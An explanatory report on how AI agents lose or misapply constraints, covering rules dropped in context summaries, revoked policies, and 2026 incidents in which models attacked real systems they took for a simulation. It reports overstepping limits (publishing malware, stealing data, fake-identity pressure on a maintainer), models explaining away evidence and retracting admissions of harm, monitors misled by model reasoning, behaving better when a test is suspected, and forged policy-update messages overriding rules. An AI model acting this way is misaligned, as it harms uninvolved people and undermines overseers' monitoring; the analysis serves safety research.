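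A company's email rule resembles the last group. If summaries lose 37% of such rules and agents break 40% of the lost ones when a conflicting request arrives, as in Chen's 81 episodes, about 15% of those requests would end in a violation. This estimate is rough because it combines different models and tasks, but even half of Chen's headline rate would be serious for a rule against leaking contracts.

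### Copying the rule past the summary

Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, is to store the rule separately and copy it word for word into the context after every summary. The software also checks that the rule is still there. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. At that length, 200 rules would take 9,400 tokens, which is nearly as long as that entire history but under 1% of a million-token window.

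Pinning didn't make agents too cautious. In a test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, agents completed 99% of them when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the full history. Adding 15 irrelevant rules caused no violations.

The method works only for rules that someone can state as a quotable sentence, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody wrote down. It also failed in 17% of runs when a recent message was falsely presented as a policy update from the operator. Labeling the rule as one that messages couldn't override lowered the failure rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine updates need a separate channel that ordinary text can't imitate.

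The software must also find the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any constraints to a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, and agents complied in 93% to 96% of tests. But the small model read only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a tool's output.

Restoring a rule may not undo everything else a summary changed. In the inbox experiment, the agent still made unauthorized deletions in 13 of 100 sessions when the first message after compaction repeated the instruction to wait. In one example, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails, so the agent had the correct rule but a wrong description of its job.

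### When the preserved rule is out of date

Suppose the company hires the external lawyer permanently and withdraws its ban on emailing that firm. A pinned copy of the ban would survive every summary and become a wrongly kept constraint. Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until someone revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. A system that preserves rules also needs to record these events and act on them.

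Agents can still act on a revoked policy after the revocation is recorded. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five agent-memory systems with an old policy and its replacement. One old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the old one first every time, although one did so only with a default filter switched off. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to ignore superseded policies reduced the rate only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was current. Filtering out revoked policies before the agent read them reduced it to zero.

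The software has to check whether a rule is still valid each time it retrieves the rule. A record of where each rule came from, called its provenance, would not have solved this problem, because both policies came from the same legitimate source.

When agents can make only a few checks, they seldom choose to check whether an inherited rule still applies. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six inherited memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory prohibited a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. In the first run, 77% of decisions followed the obsolete rule. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups on that memory, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a later experiment, adding a sentence that told agents to prioritize memories that limit one of their options raised correct decisions from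 16 to 150. The obsolete rule in that test limited the most tempting option, so the advice may work less well in other cases.

The agents nearly always followed the newer record once they saw it, probably because the archive explicitly marked it as current. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information implies but doesn't state that a memory is outdated. It found that models could recognize the conflict and still fail to apply the update.

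A rule can also become unnecessary because the agent has improved. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five past mistakes by coding agents with and without the fixes added to prevent them. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of these the mistake didn't recur even without the fix. The paper recommends retesting rules and retiring obsolete ones. But each condition had only three runs, and a mistake that occurs in 20% of runs would be absent from all three about half the time. Three runs without the mistake may be enough evidence to retire a rule about punctuation, but a rule that prevents data loss needs more.

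Several designs attach more information to each rule. Shen, Zhang and colleagues store each rule's content, its scope and the kind of action that triggers it, and restore the rule only when a new task matches. A second layer checks actions before they run. Together, the two layers eliminated the failures they had measured in GPT-5.5. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose logging which pinned rules each summary keeps or drops, the source and validity of stored memories, and any revoked entries. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that receives a short-lived authorization for each work cycle and fetches the current rules before the cycle starts, so it doesn't depend on an old copy.

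Permissions need similar limits. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studies approvals that stay active in later interactions, so that no new confirmation is needed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that there is usually no mechanism to detect this. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers address authority.

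Expiry dates suit permissions better than prohibitions. If a permission expires too early, the agent has to ask again, which usually does little harm, but if the ban on external email expires too early, the agent may leak a contract. Under the threshold rule, a prohibition against serious harm should stay unless it is very unlikely to be needed, and the passing of a date is weak evidence of that. The expiry date could instead prompt the company to review the prohibition, which would stay in force unless the company withdrew it.

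## Cyber tests that models took for simulations

An agent can also stop following a rule it still has because it decides the rule doesn't apply in its current environment. Breaking into other people's computers is normally wrong, but it is the task in a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the player must find secret data (the flag) on a practice network. The exercise permits attacks only on the practice machines. In 2026, several AI models extended that permission to the computers of real companies and people, which they took to be part of the exercise.

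Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents involving Claude models. The company disclosed three of them in July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and found the fourth in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### A false statement about the internet

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to each prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts defined which systems were in scope, meaning open to attack as part of the exercise. The models also ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

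| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it judged its setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Called nearly everything it reached a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | Tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica |
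| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted an account | Knew the company was real but assumed it was in scope |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's data | Took the system for part of the exercise |

Opus 4.7 made its mistake in four separate runs, and each of the other models in one.

If a model has read that there is no internet and then reaches a website, either the statement is wrong or the website is fake. Suspecting a fake is reasonable at first. But if the model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each thing it then sees is twice as likely on the real internet, seven independent observations shift the odds from 99 to 1 for a simulation to 128 to 99 against one. The false statement can therefore excuse a wrong first guess, but not keeping that guess through hundreds of observations. Mythos 5 took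 almost 1,900 actions and never revised its guess for long.

### Evidence explained away

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly identified signs of the real internet only three times, after about 1% of its actions. After 72% of its actions, it described what it saw as part of the simulation. Anthropic then showed each result separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. Part of this gap is reasonable, because Mythos 5 had read a statement that there was no internet and the copies had not. But a model can't discover that its first guess was wrong if it interprets each observation in light of that guess and never considers the observations together. When real security scanners installed its software, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

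The researchers also paused the transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By action 250, only about 15% did, although evidence that the internet was real had kept growing.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, or less. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, even a 1% chance that the target is real is ten times the keep-or-drop threshold of 0.1% for proceeding.

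In further experiments, the researchers used a method they call resampling: they returned to a chosen point in the transcript, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue. When they added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way.

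Unambiguous proof had a much larger effect. When a line in the output stated that the target was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The internal research model was more careful, spending roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real. But it read only 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy read 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. Gathering evidence is usually a good response to uncertainty, as when a driver brakes gently to check for ice, but it helps only if the agent would accept either answer.

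This model later recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. That may have been luck, because in replays from the same point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it kept reasoning the same way, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

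### A real target assumed to be in scope

Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with almost the same name. In its reasoning, the model described the website and users as real. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, the model said yes in 89% of answers. In 75% of answers, it said it was authorized to access the system, usually because it could reach it from the exercise network. When the researchers asked who had granted this authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not cover such a system.

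Resampling confirmed that this model's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted than on whether the system was real. With the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the real system in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate at about 67%. Adding a notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of the runs where the model still acted, it only read information. Adding a message from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

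Opus 4.7 therefore needed to check whether it had permission, and a better way to tell real systems from simulated ones would not have helped. The question of permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment a simulation either. In 87% of its reasoning steps, it referred to its targets as part of the exercise, and in about 1% it considered that they might belong to someone else. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others and considers it less worrying, partly because the model tried to end the task after accidentally making its target unreachable. The command to end it didn't work, and the model tried seven more times during the run.

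### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs.

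In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused to accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The report mentions no false statement about internet access, so such a statement probably doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior in Anthropic's case.

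AISI points to several other causes. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not prohibited them from using the internet against outsiders, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. AISI itself thus made the mistake of relying on an inherited safety judgment after the models had changed.

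In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code and edited the summary of earlier work it continued from, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions.

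After about four additions, when asked, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. A clear prohibition worked far better than facts about who was real for both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7.

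These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line changed the model's behavior. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic's line came immediately before the model's next action, while AISI's additions were in a summary, after which the model could continue for up to 50 turns. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read. With one turn in between, the reminder stopped the model in 55% of runs, and with three turns, in 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum to keep going.

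Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between words and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question, as the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Both organizations have arranged for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR appears to have published no findings on either case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a different incident, in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging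 Face. In an August 2026 security update, METR said an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Why the agent is a poor judge

An agent trying to finish an exercise can continue if it concludes that a target is fake. Mistakes that serve the task should therefore favor "fake", while ordinary mistakes about the setting should go in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, models treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, although many human developers use such files.

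This evidence is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real. Models could give valid arguments that it was real, so they were less likely to resort to invalid ones. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because a lack of ability can't explain it.

One argument was that a genuine exercise would never authorize an attack on an uninvolved person, so the person must be part of the exercise. With this reasoning, the more obviously wrong an action would be in reality, the more certain the model becomes that the situation isn't real, so the constraint fails in the cases where people need it most. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly in Anthropic's incident. It noted that publishing the software on the real internet would be unacceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

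Training may have encouraged this habit. Many of the websites and applications in Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that concludes "this isn't real" is usually right there, and its reckless actions harm nobody. Mythos 5 used this conclusion to justify reckless or dishonest behavior in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Anthropic suspects that such training biases models toward assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. But the behavior became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so the training did not obviously reward it, and Anthropic has found no single root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favor reasoning toward whatever conclusion lets the model complete its task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect.

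If so, reducing what the agent gains by continuing should help. Anthropic has deliberately impossible training tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. In a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained from the same midpoint with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

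Giving a model an acceptable way to quit may help even without retraining. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a new instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. When the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option to quit seems to work best before the model starts looking for another way to continue.

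### Taking the agent's word

In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real targets they attacked were simulated. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements alone. One reason to distrust such statements is that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal states also gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

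An automated monitor made much the same mistake. It reviews transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusually reckless behavior, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor is not a general solution, however. The monitor caught the internal research model only because its reasoning eventually identified the harm. The model's actions alone triggered no alarm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

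### Constraints that hold in both settings

An agent doesn't need to know whether a system is real if it follows the same rule either way, such as leaving alone every system that the task doesn't name. If the system is simulated, the main downside is a few unsolved exercises. The rule also gives evaluators a clear standard. In AISI's simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still counted its attacks as unsanctioned, because they fell outside the task whether or not the targets existed.

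Writing the rule down is not enough, because the effect of the reminders faded. Software could repeat the rule before every action, but Mythos 5 might still sometimes ignore it. In Anthropic's replays, the model carried on in 10% of runs right after reading the reminder, which is too often for an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

The rule also needs a source of permission that the agent can't invent. A list of allowed systems is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because no operator can list every outside system. One invalid argument in AISI's study was that the maintainer was not on the list of exclusions. The list of allowed systems should contain exact addresses, since Opus 4.7 relied on a company's name.

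Before the agent acts, an operator could also require it to identify who gave it permission. Opus 4.7 admitted that it had no authorization when asked, but an admission may not change what an agent does. The internal research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did. Having a separate program compare each action with the list is therefore safer.

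Isolating a test from the internet removes the need to rely on the agent's judgment. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off as intended, and AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. But the people running Anthropic's tests wrongly believed that the exercises were isolated, and told the models so. Someone has to test the barrier, and a monitor should stop the run if it fails. Anthropic has since built monitors that do this, and reports that they reliably catch the behavior seen in the incidents.

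Agents that need the internet to do their work can't be completely isolated. A filter can check each of their actions instead, but it can also be affected by a mistaken view of the setting. Anthropic tested a filter that it uses in its coding product. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests this may be because the research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the filter was instructed not to block.

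### Good behavior under suspicion

Newer models did better when researchers recreated the incidents in simulations. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's version used 100 scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rates were 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's rates for the newer models are higher, probably in part because Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity, and because the AI running its test tried to provoke bad behavior.

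These rates could overstate the danger. In every harmful run of Anthropic's version, the model had expressed the correct belief that the situation was at least partly fake. A model that attacks only what it correctly recognizes as a simulation may be harmless in reality. This offers limited comfort, however, because Mythos 5 said the same about real systems in the incidents. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. That rate is low, but a heavily used system could still produce many such cases.

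The rates could also understate the danger, because a model may behave well only when it suspects that someone is testing its conduct. In 2% of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be under test. The newer Anthropic models did this much more often. Anthropic credits better training for the improvement and cites lower scores for biased reasoning, but those scores also come from simulated tests. AISI's researchers say they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing tests.

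A model's harm rate could be much lower in tests than in deployment. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 20% of the difficult situations it takes for ordinary work, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 95% of tests, evaluators will measure a harm rate of 1%. If it is suspicious in only 5% of similar situations in deployment, the rate there will be 19%. Evaluators could look only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but a model doesn't always voice its suspicions.

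Evaluators can learn more from a model's stated reasons for holding back than from its rate of attempted attacks alone. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 did. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A rate of zero is therefore less reassuring for GPT-5.5, which might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Evaluators would still have to remove the obstacles and see what the model does, because these stated reasons come from the same kind of reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitor.
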